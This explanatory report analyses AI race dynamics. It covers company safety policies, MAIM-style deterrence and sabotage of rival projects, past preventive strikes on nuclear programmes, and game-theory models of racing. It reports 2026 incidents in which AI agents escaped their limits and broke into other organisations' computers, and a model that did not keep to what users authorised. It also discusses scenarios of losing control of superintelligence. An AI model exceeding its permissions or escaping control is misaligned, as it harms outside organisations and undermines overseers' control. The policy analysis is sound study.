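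Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They add that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. Some lobbyists probably believe what they say, and others may be exaggerating on purpose. People also move between companies and government. When Helberg helped recommend the Manhattan-style programme, he was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. He has since become an under secretary of state.

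Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to the danger of losing the AI race, but they recommend opposite policies, each of which would suit the company's own business. Anthropic, which buys chips, has called for tighter limits on selling them to China. The chipmaker Nvidia has argued that such limits push Chinese companies to develop their own chips and so weaken American leadership. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race.

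AI companies benefit from this fear, so a claim from them is weak evidence by itself, and somebody without the same interest should check it. The Air Force's estimates during the missile gap scare needed the same kind of check. The fear could still be well founded. People who sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglars, but burglars exist. AI companies also know more about AI than anyone else.

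Statements are more credible when they go against the speaker's interest. The commission has warned Congress about China for years, so its finding that China is still far behind in computing power is more credible than another warning would be. Similarly, an American developer would be more believable if it admitted that its nearest foreign rival was a year behind than if it claimed the rival was catching up.

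### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Fear of losing also appears in the rules that developers write for themselves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. The promise did not depend on whether other companies also stopped.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the world could become less safe, because "[t]he developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In place of the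 pledge, Anthropic promised to publish its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The argument has some force, since a single careful company achieves fairly little in Gan's model. But such a company does reduce the danger, and by stopping it might also make it easier for others to stop. Anthropic now promises least when the race is close, like the leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If every developer will pause only when it has a significant lead, none will pause in a close race.

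OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, lets the company lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

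Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop 60 per cent. Under this clause, OpenAI could in principle lower its safeguards as far as 61 per cent. If the rival had the same clause, it could not lower its own in response, because they would already be the weaker ones. The clause would therefore let the least careful developer pull the others down almost to its own level, but it would not produce an endless downward spiral.

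How reasonable this clause is depends on the danger. If anyone can download an open-weight model that helps to make a weapon, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will stop fewer attacks, because attackers can use the open-weight model instead. But each badly controlled system adds its own chance of escaping, so a rival's carelessness is no reason for OpenAI to accept a higher risk of losing control of its own systems. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after that summer's incidents, so the clause may not last in this form.

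Developers can also become less careful without changing their safety rules, by leaving less time to apply them. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had been given six months. People close to the company said competition had caused the change. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and had balanced speed and thoroughness well. It could be right, because software can run in an hour a set of questions that once took people weeks. But automated tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

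### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always make developers less careful. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work on their best models while rivals carried on, after AI agents had escaped the limits set for them and broken into other organisations' computers.

| When | What the company did | How long |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
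| August | OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models when they used tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
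| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not release this version in October |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) give each company's account of the August decisions. The Associated Press reported the September pause, and Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

The August pauses show that a company can stop briefly in a close race. A two-week pause could hardly have let China overtake, since it was about 7 per cent of the six and a half months by which American models led Chinese ones. The greater risk was of falling behind other American companies, which are closer together. But Anthropic was holding back some of its own training at the same time, so both companies lost less ground to each other, even if neither had planned it that way.

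The companies were also under pressure to pause. A company whose software breaks into another firm's computers may face lawsuits and criminal inquiries, and may lose customers who were about to give that software access to their own systems. Congress and federal regulators had begun to ask questions. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have paused too. The pauses are evidence that incidents, law and reputation can outweigh, for some weeks, the wish to be first, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that had not yet damaged its reputation.

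The shelved release is the more interesting case because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to what users had authorised it to do. OpenAI gave up an autumn release while its competitors were putting out new models every few weeks. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so the commercial loss from waiting was smaller than it looks. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra only about seven weeks after the reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Its response to a test that called for a two-year delay would be far better evidence of what it is willing to lose.

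The companies could also reverse all of the pauses on their own. Anthropic's policy change in February made future pauses more dependent on its rivals, yet it still paused training in August without a general promise to do so. Because a company's written rules and its conduct can move in opposite directions, neither reliably indicates the other.

### Foreign rivals or commercial ones

Companies and politicians often justify speed by pointing to China, but a company that feared only its American competitors would hurry too. Congress could pass one law to slow every company that sells AI in the United States, and that might be enough if the haste comes from competition among those companies. But if it comes from fear of China, the companies and the armed forces would still want to hurry and would press for exemptions.

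The two motives predict different behaviour in some situations.

| What happens | If fear of China causes the haste | If commercial competition causes it |
|---|---|---|
| America's lead over China grows | Developers spend longer on testing | Testing time stays about the same |
| An American rival releases a better model | Schedules change little | Developers bring releases forward |
| A model gains a valuable new ability | The developer guards it and shares it with the government | The developer sells it as soon as it can |
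| A law delays all American developers equally | Developers object that China will catch up | Developers mind much less |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reacted in much the same way to a Chinese and an American competitor, which suggests that he was worried about losing users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower price, and Altman said that he would bring some releases forward. In December 2025, after Google had released a stronger model, he declared a "code red" inside the company to improve ChatGPT. DeepSeek was a commercial competitor as well as a foreign company, so a quick reaction to a Chinese model is not necessarily a reaction to the Chinese state.

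Most of the other evidence also suggests that companies are rushing for commercial reasons. The people who told the Financial Times about shortened testing blamed competition between developers, and Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge applies to any careless developer, Chinese or American. The leading American companies sell their new models to the public within months, whereas a government racing for a decisive strategic advantage would probably want to keep the best ones secret. Fear of China seems to have done more to discourage binding rules than to speed companies up, and the lack of those rules leaves commercial competition with fewer limits.

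This judgement still rests on a handful of cases, and people rarely act from one motive. The companies' own records may provide better evidence. A court or a congressional committee could demand the minutes and messages from the days before a release, which would show whether managers who shortened a test were talking about China or about an American competitor. The chip controls offer another way to check. If they widen the gap with China to nine months, as Tom's Hardware expects, and American developers still give their testers only days, fear of China will be a poor explanation for the hurry.

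## Attack and sabotage to stop a rival's project

A government that fears losing a race can hurry, or it can try to stop its rival from finishing. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Bombing a half-built bomber factory is preventive, because the danger is years away and may never arrive. A pre-emptive attack hits a rival that is about to strike, for example by bombing an airfield where enemy bombers are fuelling for a raid. Most attacks on AI data centres would be preventive, because a model in training is not about to attack anyone, although many writers on AI call them "preemptive".

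A state that can defend itself today but expects to be helpless against a rival in three years may prefer to fight now. The rival could promise to leave it alone, but nobody could enforce that promise once the rival was dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that American assurances of peaceful intentions would reassure Russia. In the IAPS analysis of how China might see an American superintelligence, Oscar Delaney considers a stronger promise, in which the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacked this rule. He thinks Washington may be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

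By its own reckoning, a state gains from attacking if

**chance of the rival's dominance × harm of that dominance × share of the danger the attack removes > expected cost of the attack**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will gain lasting dominance, and rates that harm at 100. The expected harm is 30, so an attack that halved the danger would prevent 15. If the attack had a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, also rated at 100, it would add an expected harm of 10, so the government would attack. If the attack removed only a quarter of the danger, it would prevent 7.5, and the government would hold back.

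In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning against people who favour racing. They argue that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals expect to win themselves, do not understand what is at stake, or cannot see the project. Someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be decisive has to explain why the other side would not reach the same conclusion. Katzke and Futerman add that a non-nuclear attack may be more likely because it looks less dangerous to the attacker.

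Governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes since the 1940s. In the early 1960s American officials discussed crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China has never used a nuclear weapon in war, so an American attack would have started a war without preventing a nuclear strike.

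### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the same temptation to sabotage a rival's project could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage the project of any state that tries to dominate through AI, and they think this prospect would deter states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

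A rival has two reasons to sabotage a superintelligence project. The builder might use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI, which might then dominate everyone itself. An assurance of good intentions would address only the first worry. The threatened state could respond in steps.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spying | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones |
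| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, corrupting training, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by moving its data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

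Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would disable its rival's project before the project had done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could replace the scheme with something easier to verify.

The threat can keep the peace only if each side knows that the other is able and willing to carry it out, and if both can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, agree not to fortify their data centres, and build them far from cities. They also propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules, to protect its secrets.

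*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the scheme against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, others must be able to see it cross, and they must be able to explain beforehand where the line is. The other four are that the states making the threat are able to carry it out, that they are willing to, that the punishment outweighs what the other government would gain by crossing the line, and that this government weighs gains and losses at all.

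### Seeing the danger and drawing the line

A missile launch is easy to recognise, but an AI project can approach superintelligence through many small improvements. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask which of these improvements would prompt China to act. They also point out that even if a foreign government can see the data centres, it may be unable to tell what the AI inside them can do. Abecassis notes that developers themselves often cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. A model may also become much more capable after training if its users give it better tools.

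Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. He thinks this stage would last for months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis replies that this stage might pass much faster, and that waiting until then leaves almost no margin for error. Companies are automating research piece by piece, so there may be no particular day when it becomes fully automated.

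Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone knows that attacking a power grid is hostile, whereas training a better model is the ordinary business of AI companies. A vague threat against training could therefore cover almost nothing or the whole industry.

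They also suggest that small acts of sabotage could show a rival what will not be tolerated. This is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and colleagues' view that sabotage has the advantage of being easy to hide, because training runs are unpredictable. A developer who thinks a failed run was a software fault will start again, and its government will learn nothing about what the saboteur wanted. To send a message, the saboteur would have to reveal itself, which makes retaliation more likely.

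Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular, because states are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could start by spying, since security at most AI companies is lax and large data centres are hard to hide. That is reasonable for a huge training run, but less so for a new training method, which a company could test on a small part of its computers.

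Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, around the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other governments could see these more easily and would have more time to act. But states would also give up some useful AI.

### Whether sabotage would buy enough time

If hackers corrupt a training run, the developer can restore the last good copy. Physical damage lasts longer but is hard to do on a large scale. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI chips belong to many companies in many places, and their owners could cut the power once they noticed an attack. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

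Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is how Michael Mazarr of RAND summarises the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has sixteen times as much AI compute as China. If so, China would have to destroy about 94 per cent of American compute to bring the United States down to its own level.

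Sabotage too weak to end a rival's programme might still stop the rival from extending its lead. If American compute were doubling every year, losing half of it would undo a year's growth, while the American lead over China is only about six and a half months. The actual delay to the programme would probably be shorter than a year, because the researchers and their methods would survive and the remaining chips could go to the most important project.

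A threat of sabotage may delay a project without deterring anyone from starting it. Rehman and his colleagues point out that stopping voluntarily leaves a government about as badly off as having its programme destroyed, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. A government determined to race would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would know what it intended.

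The threat of attack could also make a state hurry. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. If it expects sabotage in six months, it has a reason to finish in five and skip the tests it had planned for the final month. The Lowy Institute's essay predicts similar haste in a winner-takes-all race, in which each side feels compelled to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other does.

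Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are right that secrecy and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments anyway, but a public promise to attack adds a deadline, and neither side knows when it falls. Rehman and his colleagues fear the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### Whether anyone would attack a nuclear power

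The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and even a cyberattack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer an uncertain risk of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A war over Taiwan could also remove this reluctance to attack, since a data centre would be one more target once the two countries were fighting.

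Whether a state would attack a rival's AI project depends heavily on how powerful its leaders believe AI could become. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine the conditions that would make such an attack more or less likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reads their work as showing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) warns that explaining to governments how much AI could change the world might also give officials a reason to attack. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have no such reason, but they also have little reason to prepare for losing control of it.

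In the IAPS analysis, Delaney gave rough probabilities for the American and Chinese case. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or force. He gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

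**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25**

These are one analyst's guesses. Lowering each by ten percentage points changes the result to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten changes it to 39 per cent. On the same numbers, there is about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the Americans do not back down, in which case the conflict could grow into a much larger war.

Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make those projects harder to destroy. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when either side must attack or give in. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems and infrastructure more resilient. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Protecting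 them removes a temptation to attack if progress is gradual, but if an intelligence explosion is possible, it might convince a rival that it has to attack before construction finishes.

### North Korea as a target

Hendrycks and colleagues would not rely on MAIM to restrain North Korea. They count small pariah states among the "rogue actors" that great powers should keep away from advanced chips, because deterrence requires a government that weighs costs and benefits. Still, if a North Korean project seemed close to building something dangerous, other governments would consider attacking it, a choice similar to one the United States has faced before.

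In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had the armed forces prepare a conventional strike. The planners were confident that they could destroy the reactor without spreading radioactivity over the region.

They were much less confident about what would happen next. North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first ninety days, as well as a great many civilians. A strike would also have missed any plutonium North Korea had already extracted, because nobody knew where it was. The CIA thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

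Perry kept the plan in reserve but did not recommend it. On 16 June President Clinton and his advisers were discussing sanctions and sending more troops when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had agreed to freeze the plutonium programme while the two countries negotiated. The freeze lasted eight years, longer than the delay many strikes could have caused.

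Iraq was an easier target. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. Iraq was fighting a war with Iran and did not retaliate. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme. The programme took a slower technical route, so the strike may have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making Iraq more determined to build one. Inspectors did not learn how large the programme was until after the 1991 Gulf War.

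Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. American bombers then attacked the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and two other nuclear sites. Iran retaliated with missiles against Israel and an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. American estimates of how long this set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

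Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with states weighing the risks of an attack against its benefits. Israel and the United States attacked when they expected to survive the retaliation, and the United States held back from attacking North Korea in 1994, when Seoul was in danger. North Korea is much more dangerous to attack now, because it has dozens of nuclear weapons and missiles that may be able to reach American cities.

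A strike might also achieve less against AI than one at Yongbyon would have. North Korea would need a large data centre to train a leading model, and foreign governments could probably find and destroy one. But stolen model weights, like the plutonium that had already left the reactor, would be harder to find. They could be on a disk anywhere in the country, with copies abroad. An attack on the computers running them would slow North Korea down until it found others, but could not recover the weights.

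Covert sabotage would be less risky than bombing. North Korea runs few large computers, so losing some would matter more to it than to the United States. But North Korea's isolation from the global internet makes those computers harder to reach, and hackers could not be sure that a computer used for AI had no military role. If North Korea's leaders thought the hackers were targeting their nuclear forces, even a small operation could start a crisis.

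### North Korea as a fearful onlooker

North Korea could also fear somebody else's superintelligence. Its survival depends heavily on nuclear weapons, and its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's or America's. If an attacker again has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, the chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent with a hundred targets and 61 per cent with fifty. An AI that was better at finding mobile launchers would therefore threaten North Korea long before it threatened Russia.

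Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Their example is Russia, but the reasoning fits North Korea better. North Korea cannot expect to win the race, and its government has little reason to think that a victorious United States or South Korea would leave it in power. States have attacked much stronger ones before. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because an oil embargo was about to cripple its armed forces.

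Theft would probably be North Korea's first choice, since it already has the hackers and would gain a capability as well as narrow its rivals' lead. The same hackers could try to corrupt training runs or disable a data centre's cooling. But North Korea would have to delay every leading company, American and Chinese, because any of them might build the system it feared. Attacking Chinese companies would also endanger its relations with China, its most important trading partner.

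North Korea could do more damage to the supply of chips. South Korean factories make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and North Korea's short-range missiles can reach them. Destroying them could hold back AI everywhere, but it would start a war that North Korea would almost certainly lose. North Korea would also have to attack early, because chips already in data centres would keep working. An attack a few weeks before a company finished its superintelligence would come too late, but years earlier North Korea would have little proof that the danger was real.

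North Korea is unlikely to start a war over a data centre unless its leaders believe the regime is about to fall anyway, because a missile attack on the United States would bring about the destruction they hoped to avoid. A quieter response is to make retaliation more certain by building more missiles, hiding them better and arranging for a launch even if the leaders are dead or cut off.

A North Korean law of September 2022 calls for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system of the country's nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would give the order. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions may appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. By most accounts, that system would have checked for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact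 with the high command, then left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

A North Korean version would have poorer sensors. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A machine that launched whenever its sensors reported an attack would have launched then. Rendall and colleagues add that opponents can manipulate advanced AI systems, and North Korea would be relying on its machine against an opponent with far better AI.

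Kim Jong Un also has a personal reason to hesitate, because a machine able to launch without him could start a war he did not want, and dictators seldom give anyone else that much power. He might turn it on only during a crisis. But a rival would be most likely to interfere with his communications then, and the machine might mistake a cyberattack meant to slow an AI project for the start of a war.

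## When states would rather slow down together

Threats and sabotage are ways to stop a rival that wants to keep racing. They are unnecessary if both states would rather slow down and each races only because it expects the other to. Whether two states are in that position depends on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped.

### Two games that look alike

Game theorists lay out such choices in payoff tables. In the tables below, two states each choose to hold back or to race, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for one of them. The other state has the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

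| Trust game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 12 | 1 |

The numbers for the trust game come from Katzke and Futerman. The prisoner's dilemma uses the same numbers, except that racing against a rival that holds back is worth 12 instead of 2. In both games, a state should race if its rival races, because racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 0, but both states would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If the rival holds back, a state should also hold back in the trust game but race in the prisoner's dilemma.

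Reassurance can therefore end a race only in the trust game. There, if inspectors convince each government that the other has stopped, neither has a reason to start again. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would instead see a chance to pull ahead. Ending that race would require changing the payoffs, for example with a penalty for cheating larger than the 2 points a cheat would gain.

In a trust game, a state can do better by holding back even if it isn't certain that its rival will. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 50 per cent.

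Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the case for racing, which they say treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. The writer Hunter Ash defends the prisoner's dilemma view in a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, so it can answer an attack. But Ash argues that building superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that held back could not respond once its rival had succeeded. This explains why holding back against a racing rival is so bad, but that is also true in a game where both states would rather slow down together. It does not show that a state would want to race against a rival that had stopped.

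### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman assume, as people who favour racing do, that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these beliefs make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that shares them has a reason to attack before the project is finished, and two further dangers remain even if nobody attacks.

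An AI that could overwhelm every army in the world could also overwhelm the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Katzke and Futerman think that the very rapid improvement needed for a decisive advantage would make control harder to keep.

The other danger, described earlier, is that whoever commanded such a system could seize power at home. This may worry an American voter, but it would not deter a dictator, who might see it as one of the main reasons to build the system.

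Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed, rational states are in a trust game. Their point that superintelligence would be as dangerous to its builder as to everyone else is hard to rebut. Their claim that loss of control is likely is weaker, because someone could believe that AI will improve very fast and that AI researchers will solve alignment just as fast.

Their example shows how such a government might reason. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it waits, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would build. An agreement that cut China's chance to below 10 per cent would make waiting the better choice. But if American officials put their own risk of losing control at 1 per cent, the agreement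 would have to cut China's chance to below 1 per cent, and few inspection systems could ensure that.

The danger of war could still restrain such a government. If it thought racing had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war as bad as defeat, its total risk from racing would be about 11 per cent, and it would accept a much less reliable agreement. The argument that racing is self-defeating fails for a government that fears neither war nor loss of control.

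A government may also want to win for the sake of the benefits, and not only to avoid defeat. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when that would turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. If catastrophe is *k* times as bad as victory is good, racing against a rival that has stopped is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below

**1/(k + 1)**

This limit is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A government that sees a 2 per cent risk is in a trust game only if it considers catastrophe at least 49 times as bad as victory is good. One reader of the essay adds that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would prevent their death, which would make victory seem far more valuable.

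The fear of losing does not appear in this formula, because a state cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. But it does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. Under the essay's payoffs, if a state considers defeat as bad as victory is good, it should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If it considers defeat five times as bad, it must be 71 per cent sure. Frightening stories about a rival can therefore keep a race going even between states that would prefer to stop together.

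### How large the shared danger must be

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a less hopeful conclusion with a similar model. Two countries are equally capable, and one or the other is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses a steady pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that finishes first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the steady country still finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the danger this creates.

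Accelerating against a steady rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the country pays *c* for it. The two countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

and in a trust game if the gain is smaller than *c*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| One country's payoff | Rival steady | Rival accelerates |
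|---|---|---|
| Small danger (c = 1): steady | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Small danger (c = 1): accelerate | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Large danger (c = 3): steady | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Large danger (c = 3): accelerate | 4.6 | 3.0 |

With the small danger, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does, but with the large one it should match its rival. The payoffs also imply that holding back is better when the chance that the rival is steady exceeds the gain divided by *c*. This threshold is 53 per cent when *c* is 3 and 10 per cent when *c* is 16. When *c* is 1, it is 160 per cent, so no reassurance would be enough.

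When two countries are both accelerating, neither has a reason to stop alone, however large the danger becomes. This follows from the assumption that a second reckless country adds nothing to the danger created by the first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one. With the numbers above, if joining a race added a further loss of more than 1.6, a country would do better to stay steady even while its rival accelerated.

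They also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. A country can then keep to the steady pace on condition that its rival does, and accelerate for good if the rival cheats. If the two speeds bring equal benefits in the meantime, restraint lasts as long as

**c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B)**

With a gain of 1.6 and a *c* of only 1, restraint is impossible in a single round, but in the repeated game it can last while the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 62 per cent. A country that cheats is unlikely to win before the other notices and responds, after which both share the danger and neither has an advantage. A round is in effect the time it takes to detect cheating and respond, so AGI is more likely to arrive within a round if detection is slow or progress is rapid near the end. Restraint is easier if the steady pace also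 brings greater benefits in the meantime, such as more reliable products.

All of this assumes that both countries agree on the size of *c*. Abraham and colleagues think the countries will cooperate only if they can also share information and check each other's conduct. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models risks that build up over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

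### When one state is ahead

The countries in RAND's model are equals, so it cannot show how a leader and a laggard would behave. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states with different chances of building superintelligence. Each state chooses to pause or race. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, its AI is certain to be safe. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. Four quantities determine each state's choice.

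- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When it is 1, a safe loss is worth nothing.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how much luck affects the result. When σ is small, even a small lead is nearly decisive.

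Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that a catastrophe is no worse for a state than losing everything to its rival. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be much worse, which produces four possible outcomes.

- Both pause, because a catastrophe would be so bad that neither would race even if the other did.
- Both race, because each fears defeat more than catastrophe. This includes the prisoner's dilemma.
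- The states are in a trust game, in which each will pause if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake a careful opponent.

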